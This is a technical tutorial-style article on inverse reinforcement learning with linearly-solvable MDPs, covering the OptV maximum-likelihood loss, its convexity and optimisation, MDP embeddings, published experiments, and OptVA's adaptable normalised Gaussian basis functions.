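# Learning reward or value functions from demonstrations with parameterised basis functions

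## Value functions, costs and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward or cost function from demonstrations of its behaviour. Control engineers call this inverse optimal control. The demonstrations record the states an expert passed through, the state that followed each one, and sometimes the actions taken in between. Given the demonstrations and some knowledge of the system's dynamics, an observer looks for a function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal.

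That function needs a form before it can be fitted to data. A common choice is a weighted sum of basis functions, simple building blocks such as bell-shaped bumps that each cover one region of the possible states. A designer can fix the bumps in advance, so that the observer fits only the weights. Fitting the bumps' positions and shapes as well is harder, but it lets a small number of bumps represent a much wider range of functions. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) introduced OptVA, the best-known method for fitting value functions this way, which assumes a particular class of control problems.

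### States, costs and the Bellman equation

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent picks an action in the current state x, and the system moves to a next state x' with a probability that depends only on x and the action. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Each step has a cost, and the agent's goal is to minimise the expected total cost.

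The value function v(x) is the expected total future cost when the agent starts in state x and acts optimally, so lower values are better. Many papers use rewards instead. A reward is a negative cost, so in those papers the value function has the opposite sign and agents maximise it.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, work through a small example in which a shop can hold at most two units of an item. Each period the manager orders stock and then faces random demand, which is zero with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.2. The period's cost is the number of units ordered plus the squared gap between stock and demand. In the last period, if the shelf is empty, the average cost is 1.5 for ordering nothing, 1.3 for ordering one unit and 3.1 for ordering two. The value of an empty shelf is the lowest of these, 1.3.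 The same calculation gives 0.3 for a shelf with one unit and 1.1 for a full one.

One period earlier, the manager has to add the immediate cost to the value of the resulting stock level. Ordering one unit for an empty shelf costs 1.3 now. It leaves the shelf empty again with probability 0.9 and leaves one unit over with probability 0.1, so the total is 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.5. One period before that, the total is 3.7. The optimal policy in all three periods is to order one unit when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise.

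The rule behind this arithmetic is the Bellman equation:

v(x) = minimum over actions of [ immediate cost + expected v(x') ]

An agent that knows v, the immediate costs and the transition probabilities can act optimally by looking one step ahead. Computing v from a known cost is the forward problem. It quickly becomes harder as the number of state variables grows, because n variables with M levels each have Mⁿ possible settings, and the basic method visits all of them at every stage.

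### The inverse problem

A visitor who sees only the shop's order book can easily work out the policy but can't determine the costs. Doubling every cost leaves the policy unchanged, and setting every cost to zero makes all policies optimal, including this one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. They proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. Dvijotham and Todorov instead worked in a class of problems where, they argue, the policy determines the cost.

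Behaviour cloning avoids this difficulty by training a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. Gammelli and colleagues compare cloning with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction, but it has no data for junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets absent from the data. A cloned policy's small errors also grow, because they lead it to states that the demonstrations barely cover.

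The best policy for the expert may be a poor one for a robot with different limbs or dynamics, though both can share the same goal. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot whose footstep planner used a cost recovered from demonstrations, which let the planning strategy carry over to different terrain. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Some researchers are interested in the objective itself, such as neuroscientists who want to know which costs the human motor system minimises.

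A value function transfers less well than a cost because it depends on the dynamics. If the terrain changes, v changes even where the immediate cost does not. In exchange, a value function gives a controller without any further planning, and this is the advantage Dvijotham and Todorov emphasise most. They argue that a sensible cost for walking is not hard to write down (keep the centre of mass off the ground, move at a given speed, save energy), but that computing the controller that minimises it is hard. An inverse method that repeatedly solves the forward problem in an inner loop faces the same difficulty. As a cautionary example, they cite Abbeel and colleagues, who tried to infer a cost for aerobatic helicopter flight from demonstrations and eventually recorded reference trajectories from human pilots. Forward solvers have improved a good deal since 2010, so the argument is weaker for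 walking robots than it was then. It still holds wherever one forward solution takes a lot of computation and the fitting needs hundreds of them.

### The linearly-solvable MDP

The minimum over actions is what makes the Bellman equation awkward. The linearly-solvable MDP, or LMDP, gets rid of it by changing what the agent chooses. The model has a state cost q(x) ≥ 0 and passive dynamics p(x'|x), the probabilities of next states when the agent exerts no control. Instead of picking an action, the agent picks the next-state probabilities π(x'|x) directly. It may use only next states that the passive dynamics allow, and it pays for any departure from them. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

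KL(π||p) = Σ π(x'|x) log [ π(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ]

where the sum runs over next states x'. The divergence is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise. The total cost of a step is q(x) + KL(π||p). Without the second term, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out, the problem would be trivial, since the controller could jump at once to the cheapest state. Some versions, among them *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014), multiply q by a constant that sets the balance between the two terms.

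*Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) illustrates the trade-off with a coin that is fair if left alone. Heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing, so leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails every time removes the state cost but adds a divergence cost of log 2, about 0.69. The best choice is to bias the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Partial control is typical of these problems because the divergence rises most steeply as the outcome approaches certainty.

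Todorov also sets out the derivation step by step. The Bellman equation for this cost is

v(x) = q(x) + min over π of Σ π(x'|x) [ log ( π(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ) + v(x') ]

Now define the desirability z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where future costs are small. Since v(x') = −log z(x'), the bracket becomes the logarithm of π(x'|x) divided by p(x'|x)z(x'). That looks like another KL divergence, except that the numbers p(x'|x)z(x') do not add up to one. Their sum is

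G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

which is the average of z over the next states that the passive dynamics would produce. Dividing by G[z](x), and putting its logarithm outside the minimum to compensate, gives

v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x) + min over π of KL( π || p z / G[z] )

A KL divergence reaches its smallest value, zero, exactly when its two arguments agree. So the optimal policy is

π(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x)

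The agent takes the passive probabilities, tilts them towards desirable states and rescales. Only v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x) remains of the Bellman equation, and in terms of z that is linear. The general form is

λ z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x)

The number λ depends on how the problem counts total cost. In a first-exit problem, costs add up until the system reaches one of a set of terminal states, and λ = 1. The values at the terminal states are given, so z can be found by solving one system of linear equations. In an average-cost problem, the system runs for ever and the agent minimises cost per step, so v measures how much worse or better a state is than the long-run average. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the linear operator on the right-hand side, z is the matching eigenvector, and the optimal average cost is −log λ. If later costs are discounted by a factor α per step, the equation becomes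 z = exp(−q)G[z^α], which is not linear.

The smallest first-exit problem has one ordinary state with q = 1 and one terminal state with cost zero, so z = 1 at the terminal state. Under the passive dynamics, the agent stays or leaves with probability one half each. The linear equation for the ordinary state is then z = e⁻¹(z/2 + 1/2), which gives z ≈ 0.225, or v ≈ 1.49. The optimal agent leaves with probability 0.816 at each step. Without control, the expected total cost would be 2.

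An LMDP may not be the problem that someone used to ordinary MDPs wanted to solve. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that physical systems really do have passive dynamics, and that one can build an LMDP to approximate a traditional MDP, usually with very similar results though without any guarantee. Todorov reports two such approximations. In a grid world, the LMDP's values matched those of the original MDP with an R² of 0.986. In a machine-repair problem, the R² was 0.993, and the policy from the LMDP cost 1.01 times the optimum, against 1.64 for random choices. These are small textbook problems, so the results show that the approximation can be good but give little evidence of how often it is.

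The linear equation also makes the forward problem faster to solve. In *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) report that, on a car-on-a-hill task, iterating the equation took a tenth as long as policy iteration and a hundredth as long as value iteration, the two classical methods, and that all three reached equally good controllers.

### Continuous states and time

Robots and limbs move through continuous states, and for them the counterpart of the LMDP is a controlled diffusion:

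dx = a(x) dt + B(x) (u dt + σ dω)

Here a(x) is the drift, which collects gravity, springs and whatever else acts when the agent does nothing. The control signal u is an ordinary vector, such as a set of torques. The term dω is Brownian noise and σ sets its size. The matrix B(x) multiplies control and noise alike, so the two act in the same directions. On a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, for instance, both torque and noise change the velocity, and neither moves the angle directly. The cost per unit of time is

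q(x) + ‖u‖² / (2σ²)

The same control thus has a lower cost as noise grows, which is odd. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) argues intuitively that the agent needs more effort to counteract strong noise, so the cost function should penalise effort less. The less intuitive, algebraic reason is that writing the continuous-time Bellman equation in terms of z produces two quadratic terms, one from the control cost and one from the noise. With this scaling they cancel and leave a linear equation. The optimal control is u = −σ²B(x)ᵀ∇v(x), which pushes the state down the slope of the value function in the directions the motors can move it.

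To get back to an LMDP, one cuts time into steps of length h. The passive dynamics become a Gaussian distribution,

p(x'|x) = N( x + h a(x), h σ² B(x)B(x)ᵀ )

with state cost h q(x). The 2010 paper prints an additional term hB(x)u in this mean, but that term belongs to the controlled dynamics, and the 2012 chapter has the mean without it. A control u shifts the Gaussian by hB(x)u and leaves its spread alone. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted Gaussians is h‖u‖²/(2σ²), exactly the quadratic control cost over one step. The LMDP does allow the agent to choose next-state distributions that no u could produce, but as h shrinks this extra freedom stops mattering. With h above zero the match is approximate. Dvijotham and Todorov nonetheless prefer fairly large steps, which usually gave them better results for a given number of samples and basis functions.

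### Fitting a model to data

Most methods that infer a value function from behaviour use maximum likelihood. A model with adjustable parameters assigns a probability to each recorded transition. The likelihood is the probability it assigns to the whole record, and fitting the model means choosing the parameters that maximise it. In practice, people minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which gives the same parameters and turns a product of transition probabilities into a sum.

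The minimisation usually uses the gradient, the list of the function's slopes with respect to each parameter, since a small step against the gradient lowers the function. These steps can end at a local minimum, a point no higher than those nearby but not necessarily the lowest overall. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. For LMDPs, the negative log-likelihood is convex in the values and in the weights of fixed basis functions, but not in the positions and widths of adjustable ones.

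The two-state system from above illustrates the inverse problem. An observer knows that the passive dynamics leave half the time, and sees an expert leave on 816 of 1,000 occasions. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the exit probability is therefore 0.816. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of leaving, 0.816 to 0.184, equal the ratio of the two desirabilities, which is about 4.4. The logarithm of this ratio gives v ≈ 1.49. Solving the Bellman equation for the cost then gives q = v + log G[z] ≈ 1.49 − 0.49 = 1. The observer recovers the cost without having to guess one and solve for the behaviour it would produce.

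### From Kalman to 2010

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. The usual starting point, however, is Kalman's 1964 paper, in which he looked for all the quadratic costs that make a given linear control law optimal for a linear system with a single control. Kalman was interested in control theory, including stability, and the control law was known in advance. Later engineers turned the idea into a design method that used no data. They picked a function that guaranteed stability, treated it as an optimal value function, and calculated the cost for which it would be one.

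The use of data in the inverse problem came from machine learning. Osa and colleagues trace the name inverse reinforcement learning to Russell in 1998. Ng and Russell published algorithms two years later, including one for the realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Over the next decade, most methods treated the reward as the unknown and represented it as a weighted sum of hand-designed features. They solved the forward problem repeatedly while adjusting the weights.

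The linear Bellman equation comes from a separate line of work. It relies on a logarithmic transformation long known in physics, which Fleming and Mitter brought into control theory. According to Dvijotham and Todorov, the transformation then went unused for over thirty years, until Kappen, for diffusions, and Todorov, for discrete time, independently turned it into a method for solving control problems. In 2010 Dvijotham and Todorov combined the two lines of work. Like the engineers, they started with the value function and then computed the cost by an explicit formula, but they inferred the value function from recorded transitions instead of relying on a designer's guess. They described the result as the first inverse method that avoids solving the forward problem.

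## Estimating a value function by maximum likelihood

Dvijotham and Todorov's OptV algorithm fits a value function to an expert's moves in an LMDP. It assumes the passive dynamics are known and searches for the values v(x) that make the recorded moves most probable. The simplest version represents v as a lookup table with one adjustable number per state.

### The loss

The data are N pairs (xₙ, x'ₙ), each a state and the state that followed it. The pairs don't have to come from complete trajectories. An optimal agent moves from xₙ to x'ₙ with probability

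p(x'ₙ|xₙ) exp(−v(x'ₙ)) / Σ p(x'|xₙ) exp(−v(x'))

and the negative logarithm of this is

−log p(x'ₙ|xₙ) + v(x'ₙ) + log Σ p(x'|xₙ) exp(−v(x'))

The first term does not depend on v, so it plays no part in the fit. Adding up the other two over all the data, and collecting the terms that belong to the same state, gives the loss that OptV minimises:

L(v) = Σ a(x') v(x') + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x'))

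Here a(x') counts the transitions that end in x', and b(x) counts those that start in x. The first sum favors low values at states the expert often entered. The second penalizes low values at every state the expert could have entered, so lowering all values by the same amount does not improve the likelihood.

OptV never solves the forward problem, because the cost q does not appear in L. For any guess at v, the formula for the optimal policy gives the transition probabilities directly. Evaluating the loss once takes little more than multiplying the matrix of passive transition probabilities by the vector exp(−v). The search needs no constraints, because any list of values is optimal for some state cost. An explicit formula gives that cost once v has been fitted. The same fit works for first-exit and average-cost problems, but with a discount factor α it returns αv instead of v.

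### Why counts are enough

L depends on the data only through a and b, so an observer who knows how often the expert left and entered each state does not need to record which departure led to which arrival. Using only these counts also saves time when there are more transitions than states.

Statisticians know the same likelihood as a model of choice. *ChoiceRank* (2016) models how people click from page to page on a website. In the general form of the model, a user on page i moves to a linked page j with probability proportional to w(i,j)λ(j), where w is the weight of the link and λ(j) the attractiveness of the page. This is the optimal policy of an LMDP if w is the passive probability and λ the desirability z. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that the arrival and departure counts are a minimal sufficient statistic, meaning they are the coarsest summary that keeps all the information in the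 data about λ. *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023) connects this result to the standard choice model that Luce published in 1959. It treats each departure as a choice from the set of reachable pages, and the fit needs only how often people faced each set and how often they chose each page.

In practice, the counts can be enough to estimate transition probabilities fairly well. Maystre and Grossglauser estimated the probability of each click in a dataset of 1.2 billion clicks among 2.3 million pages of the English Wikipedia, using only the links and the page totals. Their error, measured by KL divergence, was about a third of the error from assuming that clicks are proportional to the target page's traffic. The improvement was smaller for bicycle trips between docking stations in New York. They point out that distance makes some trips harder than others, which equal link weights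 don't reflect. In an LMDP, the passive dynamics would have to account for these differences.

All of this assumes that the expert follows the LMDP formula. If the expert does not, the discarded pairings may show it, because a fitted value function predicts a count for every pair of states, which can be compared with the observed count. The full record is therefore worth keeping, even though OptV does not use it.

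### A worked example

Suppose that the passive dynamics lead from state A to B or C with probability 1/2 each, and that 80 of an expert's 100 recorded moves from A go to B. The loss is

L = 80 v(B) + 20 v(C) + 100 log( ½ exp(−v(B)) + ½ exp(−v(C)) )

Let δ = v(C) − v(B). Then v(B) cancels, leaving

L = 20δ + 100 log(1 + exp(−δ)) − 100 log 2

The slope of this function is 20 − 100/(1 + exp(δ)), which is zero when exp(δ) = 4. So the fit gives v(C) − v(B) = log 4, or about 1.39, and the fitted policy moves to B 80% of the time.

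The data determine v only up to an additive constant. Values of 0 for B and 1.39 for C fit as well as 10 and 11.39, because adding a constant to every v multiplies every z by the same factor, which cancels from the policy. The constant is irrelevant in an average-cost problem, where only differences in v between states matter. In a first-exit problem, the known value of a terminal state can fix the constant if the data connect that state to the others. The data also don't determine the value of A, because no recorded move had A among its possible destinations.

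The estimate of δ depends heavily on the passive dynamics p. If these had led to B with probability 0.8, the same 100 moves would give δ = 0, because an expert who exerted no control would have produced them. OptV attributes every deviation from p to the expert's preferences, so any error in p carries over into the estimated values.

The data can also leave more than one constant undetermined. Suppose the record includes moves from another state, D, which lead only to E or F. These moves determine v(F) − v(E) but not v(E) − v(B). If all 100 moves from A go to B, the loss keeps falling as δ grows, so no finite δ minimises it.

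Maystre and Grossglauser give the exact condition for avoiding both problems. It uses a graph with an arrow from state i to state j whenever some recorded departure could have gone to either and went to j. A best fit exists, and is unique up to one constant, exactly when every state can be reached from every other by following the arrows. Checking this from the counts alone takes more computation than the fit itself, so Maystre and Grossglauser instead put a gamma prior on each λ, which in effect adds a few arrivals at every state and penalises large λ. With suitable prior parameters, the best fit always exists and is unique.

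### Convexity

To prove that L is convex in v, start from any value function and move in a straight line, so that the values after a distance t are v(x) + t d(x) for some direction d. The first sum in L is linear in t. For each starting state x, the second sum contains the function

g(t) = log Σ p(x'|x) exp( −v(x') − t d(x') )

Let π_t be the optimal policy for the values v + td. The first derivative of g is g'(t) = −Σ π_t(x'|x) d(x'), which is minus the average of d over the next states. The second derivative is the variance of d over those states. A variance is never negative, so g is convex. L is the sum of a linear function and functions like g with non-negative weights b(x), so it is convex in every direction. This holds for any passive dynamics. Functions like g, which are logarithms of sums of exponentials, are called log-sum-exp functions.

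In inverse reinforcement learning, the negative log-likelihood is not always convex in the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines it for agents in ordinary MDPs who choose better actions more often but not always. It is convex if the dynamics are deterministic. With stochastic dynamics it may not even be quasiconvex, so a reward on the line between two others can fit the demonstrations worse than both. The counterexample has only two time steps, two states and two actions.

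OptV loses convexity if one fits z instead of v. The loss becomes

L(z) = −Σ a(x') log z(x') + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

in which the first sum is convex and the second is concave. In the example above, set z(C) = 1 and call the other desirability s. Apart from a constant, the loss is 100 log(1 + s) − 80 log s. It has its minimum at s = 4, but it curves downwards once s exceeds about 8.5.

Dvijotham and Todorov tried minimising over z and found it slower and prone to local minima. It is slower because the loss can be nearly flat far from the minimum. At s = 1,000, the slope with respect to s is only 0.02, while the slope with respect to δ = log s is 19.9. The local minima are harder to explain, because taking logarithms is a smooth one-to-one change of variables and cannot create or remove them. Maystre and Grossglauser note for their equivalent model that every local optimum is therefore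 global in either form. Most likely the 2010 searches stopped on flat stretches of the loss, or used a representation of z that could not take every positive value.

### The gradient and Newton's method

The slope of the loss with respect to the value of a state y is

∂L/∂v(y) = a(y) − Σ b(x) π(y|x)

where π is the optimal policy for the current values. This is the observed number of arrivals at y minus the number that the current values predict. If the expert entered y more often than predicted, the slope is positive and a downhill step lowers v(y), which makes y more attractive. At the minimum, the two numbers agree for every state.

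Dvijotham and Todorov use Newton's method, which also needs the second derivatives. Their matrix, the Hessian, has the entries

H(y, y') = Σ b(x) [ π(y|x) 1(y = y') − π(y|x) π(y'|x) ]

where 1(y = y') is one on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Each step replaces the loss with a quadratic function that has the same slopes and curvatures at the current point, and moves to the minimum of that quadratic by solving a system of linear equations. The quadratic may be a poor match further away, so a full step can overshoot. A backtracking line search deals with this by shortening the step until the loss falls by enough.

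In the example, the iteration starts at δ = 0, where the model predicts 50 arrivals at each state. The slope there is −30 and the curvature is 25, so the first step goes to δ = 1.2. The next two steps reach 1.377 and then 1.386, which is log 4 to three decimal places. The undetermined constant makes the Hessian singular, so a program has to fix one value or add a small number to its diagonal before it can solve the equations.

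For a large number of states, solving those equations is the expensive part. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, which contains an earlier statement of the same loss, reports that the Hessian's diagonal entries tend to dominate. Todorov therefore kept only the diagonal, so that each step divides one list of numbers by another. The algorithm of Maystre and Grossglauser also avoids the Hessian. Without the prior, and in the notation of LMDPs, it repeats the update

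z(y) ← a(y) / Σ [ p(y|x) b(x) / G[z](x) ]

where the sum runs over the states x that can lead to y. Each round takes two passes through the list of possible transitions. On a web graph with 128 billion links and made-up traffic counts, one round took about 39 minutes on a single machine. The rounds are cheap for a problem of that size, but there may be many of them: the Wikipedia fit took 795.

### Weights on fixed features

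A lookup table has as many unknowns as there are states. To reduce the number, an observer can write the value function as a weighted sum of fixed features,

v(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

and fit only the weights. A straight line in the space of weights is also a straight line in the space of values, so the proof of convexity carries over and L is convex in w. The lookup table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to one there and zero elsewhere.

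By the chain rule, the slope with respect to a weight is

∂L/∂wᵢ = Σ a(y) fᵢ(y) − Σ b(x) Σ π(y|x) fᵢ(y)

The first term is the total of feature i over the states the expert entered. The second is the total expected under the current weights from the same starting points. At the best fit, the two totals are equal for every feature, but the observed and expected numbers of arrivals at individual states may still differ. For example, with a single bump covering 50 states, the fit matches only the bump's average height over arrivals.

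*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that several methods for fitting rewards have gradients of the same form, the observed value of a quantity minus its expected value. In those methods, the quantity is the derivative of an action's long-run value with respect to a reward parameter, and the exact versions have to solve the forward problem at every gradient step. In OptV, the corresponding derivative is just the feature fᵢ.

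Well-chosen fixed features can make the problem much smaller. Ha and Choi (2016), in *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, simulated a robot moving through 25 rooms arranged in five groups, with 2,500 sampled states. They built features by repeatedly applying the passive dynamics, which merges states that the robot can easily drift between. With 421 features they recovered the values and costs almost exactly. With 25, the fit still showed which groups of rooms the robot preferred, but with some error. A coarse fit also provides a starting point for a finer one. The data were exact visit frequencies, as in most tests of OptV. Ha and Choi's features depend only on the dynamics, whereas adapting the shapes of the bases to the demonstrations makes the problem non-convex in the shape parameters.

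### Treating an ordinary MDP as an LMDP

*On a Probabilistic Approach for Inverse Data-Driven Optimal Control* (2023) points out that the LMDP approach assumes the agent can set the state transitions directly. A robot with eight fixed actions cannot do this, so one has to embed its MDP in an LMDP before applying OptV.

The embedding looks for passive dynamics p and a state cost q that give every original action its original price. Suppose that action u leads from x to x' with probability P(x'|x,u), and that the MDP's cost is l(x) + c(u), a state cost plus an action cost. In the LMDP, choosing the same next-state probabilities costs q(x) plus a KL divergence, so the requirement is

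l(x) + c(u) = q(x) + Σ P(x'|x,u) log [ P(x'|x,u) / p(x'|x) ]

for every state and action. In the inverse problem the state cost l is unknown. Dvijotham and Todorov get round this by assuming that the action cost is known and noticing that l and q enter only through their difference. With k actions and k possible next states, each state has k equations, linear in the k logarithms log p(x'|x) and the difference l(x) − q(x). The requirement that the probabilities add up to one supplies the last equation. So the observer can work out the passive dynamics first and run OptV afterwards.

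Suppose a state has two neighbours, B and C, and one action aimed at each. An action reaches its target with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the other neighbour. If the actions cost the same, the passive probabilities are 1/2 each by symmetry, and each action has a divergence cost of 0.368. If the action for C costs 1 more, the passive probability of C drops to 0.22, so the embedding makes the target of the lower-cost action more likely under the passive dynamics.

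The match is exact for the listed actions, but the LMDP agent can also choose others. If B and C are equally good, it can leave the passive dynamics unchanged and incur no divergence cost, while the original agent has to choose an action and incur the equivalent of 0.368. The LMDP can therefore underestimate a state's optimal cost in the MDP, especially where the choice of direction hardly matters. In forward problems, Todorov converts the solution back by replacing each optimal set of probabilities with the nearest original action. He explains in the supplementary notes that an exact embedding may not exist when there are more actions than possible next states, though he expects this to be rare. No theorem bounds the error, so the support for the embedding comes from experiments.

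### Tests with lookup tables

Dvijotham and Todorov ran one such experiment in a grid world with obstacles. Each action moves the agent to a chosen neighbouring square, diagonals included, with probability 0.9. Otherwise the agent moves to one of the other neighbours, chosen uniformly at random. The cost depends only on the square, and the discount factor is 0.5. The expert solved this ordinary MDP, so OptV fitted a slightly wrong model. The embedding produced uniform passive dynamics.

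OptV's inferred policy had a cost 6% above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it at size 40. Its inferred values were also close to the true ones. Of the three older methods compared, those of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and colleagues recovered the optimal policy exactly, as theory guarantees, but did not recover a cost. Ng and Russell's method produced a cost, but the values computed from it were quite different from the true ones. OptV was substantially faster than all three at every grid size.

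The small errors are encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. All the methods received the true visit frequencies under the optimal policy, as if the expert had supplied an infinite record. And a discount factor of 0.5 makes a cost ten steps away count for about a thousandth of its full amount, so the test provides little evidence about tasks that require long-range planning.

The second comparison used an inverted pendulum, with the angle and velocity divided into a 70-by-70 grid. The goal was to bring the pendulum close to vertical at low speed. This time the expert was optimal for an LMDP, so OptV had the right model, and the algorithms received the expert's exact transition probabilities. OptV recovered the policy with a relative error below 10⁻⁹, and the recovered policy had an average cost of 13.06. The policies from Syed's and Abbeel's methods had costs of 57.21 and 41.15,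 and both methods took orders of magnitude longer to run.

OptV's near-perfect score confirms that the mathematics and the program are correct, since with the correct model and perfect data, anything worse would have indicated a bug. The other methods' scores are harder to interpret. Those methods need a finite list of actions, and to limit the running time Dvijotham and Todorov gave Syed's method 70 torque levels and Abbeel's only 10. Coarse actions probably account for some of the gap, though Syed's method did worse than Abbeel's despite its finer list. The comparison shows that the older methods had difficulty with a problem of this size on 2010 hardware, but not how good their policies would have been with finer actions and more time.

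A lookup table does much worse with a finite set of recorded transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov sampled 12,000 transitions from a second pendulum task, in which the pendulum had to swing like a metronome, and OptV with a lookup table did quite poorly. Todorov had earlier tried the method on a car that must climb a hill, with 20 transitions from each state of a 101-by-101 grid. Even then, no transition landed in some states, and he could not infer values for them.

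A lookup table treats neighbouring states as unrelated. One remedy is to penalise differences between their values. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) added the squared differences to OptV's loss. Squares of linear functions are convex, so the whole loss stays convex. On artificial data, where they knew the true value function, the penalty cut the squared error on held-out data by 88.1%.

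They then applied the method to real worms moving across plates with a temperature gradient. A state was the temperature a worm felt together with its rate of change. For the passive dynamics, the researchers assumed that a worm left to itself keeps going in the same direction, with some random noise. Values that depended on both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than values that depended on temperature alone. Well-fed worms headed for the temperature at which they had grown up, and used the rate of change to get there. Starved worms avoided that temperature and seemed to respond only to how warm it was. In worms without the AFD neurons, which sense changes in temperature, the dependence on the rate of change disappeared. This agrees with what biologists already knew about these neurons. Because the fit did not use that knowledge, the agreement is better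 evidence for the fitted values than a good likelihood would be. The passive dynamics remain an assumption, although the researchers chose the noise levels by how well the model predicted held-out data.

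## Basis functions whose position and shape can change

A lookup table needs data for every state it covers. The 70-by-70 grid for the inverted pendulum has 4,900 cells, so 12,000 transitions average fewer than three per cell. A robot arm with two joints has four state variables (two angles and two velocities), and the same resolution gives 24 million cells, almost all of which would have no data.

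A weighted sum of basis functions, v(x) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x), replaces the table with a few functions that each cover a region. One recorded transition affects the estimate across the region around it, and the sum also gives a value to states the expert never entered. But the sum can only take shapes the bases allow. Designers of cost functions often know which features matter, such as speed or energy, but few people could sketch a value function in advance, because it depends on everything that happens later. Dvijotham and Todorov accept that cost features are easier to design, but point out that methods based on them still need features for values or policies to solve the forward problem.

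### A valley that fixed bases miss

Suppose the true value function of a one-dimensional problem is close to zero except for a valley of depth 2 at x = 3:

v(x) = −2 exp(−2(x − 3)²)

The observer has two bumps of the right width, fixed at x = 2 and x = 4. At x = 3, each has a height of only 0.135. The best least-squares fit gives both a weight of −0.72. The fitted function therefore has dips of depth 0.72 at 2 and 4, and rises to −0.20 at 3, where the true function is lowest. A controller using this function would steer away from the expert's target into one of the false dips.

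Doubling the width of the bumps merges the two dips into one shallow trough, about 0.75 deep at x = 3 and 0.70 deep at x = 2 and 4. Moving one of the original bumps to x = 3 and giving it a weight of −2 reproduces the valley exactly, without using the other bump.

More fixed bumps would also work here. Placing one every half unit from 0 to 6 gives 13 bumps, including one at x = 3. The same spacing requires 169 bumps in two dimensions and 28,561 in four.

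Crowded bumps also cause numerical problems. Neighbouring bumps become nearly identical, so very different weights give nearly the same function, and small errors in the data cause large errors in the weights. *An inverse-stochastic-control Galerkin estimator for drift potentials* (Nakano, 2026) describes this problem in a method that fits a value function to the recorded positions of a randomly moving particle or animal. With fixed Gaussian bumps, the fit reduces to one system of linear equations, which becomes severely ill-conditioned as the centres get denser. In the experiments, Nakano keeps the number of bumps fixed and adds a small penalty on large weights.

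Nakano also calculates how quickly the number of bases can grow with the data. For smooth splines in one dimension, according to the error bound, the number should grow roughly as the fourteenth root of the number of trajectories, so doubling the bases requires about 16,000 times as much data. This rate comes from balancing two upper bounds, and real problems may need much less data, but it is still a reason to prefer a few well-placed bases to a dense grid.

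### OptVA's normalised Gaussians

OptVA gives each basis function its own vector of shape parameters θᵢ:

fᵢ(x; θ) = exp(θᵢ·s(x)) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·s(x))

The vector s(x) contains the number 1, the state variables, and all their squares and pairwise products. For a pendulum with angle x₁ and velocity x₂, it is (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). The dot product θᵢ·s(x) can therefore be any quadratic function of the state. Its exponential is a bell-shaped bump if the quadratic falls off in every direction. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them gives the basis functions fᵢ, which are positive and add up to one at every state.

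With a single state variable and θᵢ = (α, β, γ), the exponential is exp(α + βx + γx²). If γ is negative, completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian bump with

centre c = −β/(2γ), variance σ² = −1/(2γ), height exp(α + c²/(2σ²))

For example, θᵢ = (−18, 12, −2) gives the bump that fits the valley above, with its centre at x = 3, a height of 1 and a variance of 0.25.

In several dimensions, the quadratic is α + b·x − ½xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. The bump's centre is P⁻¹b, and its covariance matrix, P⁻¹, sets the widths and tilt of its elliptical contours. In θᵢ, the coefficient of xₖ² is −½Pₖₖ, and the coefficient of a product xₖxₗ is −Pₖₗ.

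The exponential is Gaussian only if P is positive definite, meaning xᵀPx is positive for every nonzero x. Dvijotham and Todorov call the exponential Gaussian without mentioning this condition, and their formula does not enforce it. A search over θ can therefore reach a P for which the exponential grows without limit in some direction, but the normalisation makes this harmless.

### Redundant parameters

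Adding the same vector c to every θᵢ multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(c·s(x)), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the basis functions do not change. If c subtracts a large enough number from the coefficient of every square and leaves the other coefficients alone, every P becomes positive definite. Any set of bases of this form is therefore identical to a set of normalised true Gaussians, and the optimiser needs no constraint to keep the covariances valid.

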